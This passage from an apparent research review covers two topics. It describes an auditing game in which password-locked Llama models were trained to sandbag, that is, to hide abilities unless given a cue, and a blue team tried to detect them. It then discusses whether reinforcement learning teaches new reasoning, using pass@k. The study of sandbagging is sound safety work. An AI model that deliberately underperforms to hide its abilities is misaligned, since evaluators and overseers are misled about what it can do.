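Even when a model clearly had an ability beforehand, it was not necessarily hiding it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* tested whether experts could tell models that hid abilities from models that didn't. A red team prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, were versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct trained to imitate a much smaller model unless a cue was present. Cedar held back on many tasks, while Oak did so only on hacking exercises. The other three, Baobab, Maple and Yew, hid nothing, though two of them had odd habits meant to attract suspicion, such as using double negatives or switching languages.

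A blue team had to identify which of five models were sandbagging. Without being allowed to train them, it classified only one correctly and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". It had relied heavily on prompts that raised scores, but some honest models responded to prompts more strongly than Cedar did.

The blue team could then train the models. For each task, it trained the model repeatedly on one correct solution from a stronger model and kept the version that scored best on the evaluation. This raised Cedar above the level it reached with its password, and the team identified it as locked. But Baobab also gained 10 points on GPQA Diamond, and so did a known honest model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on a set of reasoning tasks. The team continued to suspect Baobab and ultimately classified two of the five models correctly.

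Oak shows that even a sandbagger's gain can overstate what it was hiding. Analysis after the game found that one demonstration raised Oak's score on the hacking exercises by about 35 points, while Oak's password raised it by only 13. Removing the lock doesn't explain the other roughly 22 points, which may have come from another dormant ability, a skill taught by the demonstration, or luck in choosing the best version.

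In tic-tac-toe, the demonstration almost certainly taught the answer. Training on a single winning game took most models close to a perfect score, because the opponent always replied in the same way and the model could repeat the winning moves. If the model moves first, there are at most 9 × 7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 945 sequences of its own moves, so specifying the winning one takes fewer than ten bits. Since a small task can be taught with so little information, EDL is good evidence of a dormant ability only if the test questions are too varied for a short recipe to solve.

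Transfer to other tasks did not distinguish recovered abilities from newly taught ones either. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an honest model, on one programming solution raised its score on the reasoning tasks by 10 points, as much as training on those tasks did, which is a sign that the ability was dormant. Oak was a sandbagger, but training it on other tasks barely raised its hacking score.

A higher score after training is weak evidence that a model was hiding an ability if honest models often improve too. Suppose one model in twenty sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, and that training on a demonstration raises the scores of all sandbaggers and a fifth of honest models by at least ten points. Among 1,000 models, 50 sandbaggers and 190 honest models would then improve by that much, so only 21% of those 240 models would have been hiding anything. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*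 recommends this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging, which an auditor can do without knowing why the score was low.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds reasoning or sharpens it

UNLOCK's mathematics experiments assume that post-training mostly brings out what a base model can already do. For reinforcement learning, researchers dispute this. The argument turns on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a question is correct. If a model solves a question with probability p on each attempt, then

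pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model solves a question 1% of the time, its pass@1 on that question is 1% and its pass@128 is 72%. Pass@k with a large k therefore reveals abilities that a single attempt would usually miss.

Suppose a base model solves each of 100 questions 5% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves 70 of them every time and never solves the other 30. Its pass@1 has risen from 5% to 70%, but its pass@128 has fallen from almost 100% to 70%. Training has made the model much more useful without enabling it to solve anything new.

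*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning usually recovers abilities the base model already has. If training added reasoning, the trained model should solve more questions than its base model when both get many attempts. The study found that models trained with standard reinforcement learning often did not, and that training sometimes reduced the range of questions a model could solve. Base models already found correct solutions within 128 or 1,024 attempts. Results from many of the methods described earlier also support this view, since changes in sampling, a few opening words or even random rewards can reproduce part of the gain.

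The small amount of feedback in reinforcement learning also seems to support this view, though it doesn't rule out new learning on its own. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* cites an argument by Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab that reinforcement learning supplies only a few bits per episode. A reward that records only right or wrong supplies at most one bit, but 100,000 episodes could still supply up to 100,000 bits.

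The other side can object that success at a large k may be luck. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of getting any given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* addresses this objection by checking mathematical solutions by hand and including programming problems, where unit tests make a lucky guess much less likely to succeed.

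A deeper objection is that occasional success doesn't show that a model has an ability. A language model gives almost every possible text some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any proof, but that doesn't mean it can prove everything. If training raises the chance of success from one in a million to nine in ten, calling this sharpening hides most of the change. Picking out the one correct solution among 1,024 also requires a way to recognise it, which an ordinary user often lacks. An attacker who can test whether malicious code works doesn't have this problem, so a large k may be the right measure for dangerous abilities.

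*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts the pass@k test but disputes how far the earlier result extends. Standard reinforcement learning trains a model on its own successes, so the model learns nothing from a problem it never solves. If the model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and training samples 16 answers at a time, only about one batch in 625 will contain a success. Problems that would require new reasoning therefore provide almost no signal. On this view, the limit comes from the training procedure, and a curriculum that controls the order and difficulty of the problems can raise it.

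The evidence for sharpening is strongest for standard reinforcement learning at the sampling budgets researchers have tried. It does not extend to all reinforcement learning, and it applies even less to distillation, which gives a model solutions it might never have produced itself.

Pass@k is also a weak test of whether a model lacks an ability, because it covers only one prompt. A base model may fail a thousand times because the prompt suits it poorly, much as a password-locked model fails without its password.

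UNLOCK offers a way to check whether steering recovered an ability or taught a new one. An experimenter could sample 1,000 answers to each question from the unsteered model and keep the questions it never solves. The true success rate on any one of these is probably below 0.3%. If the steered model then solved a fifth of them on its first attempt, and did so again on a second run, it more likely had a dormant ability that the 1,000 samples missed, because a fixed vector per layer could hardly have taught it that much mathematics.
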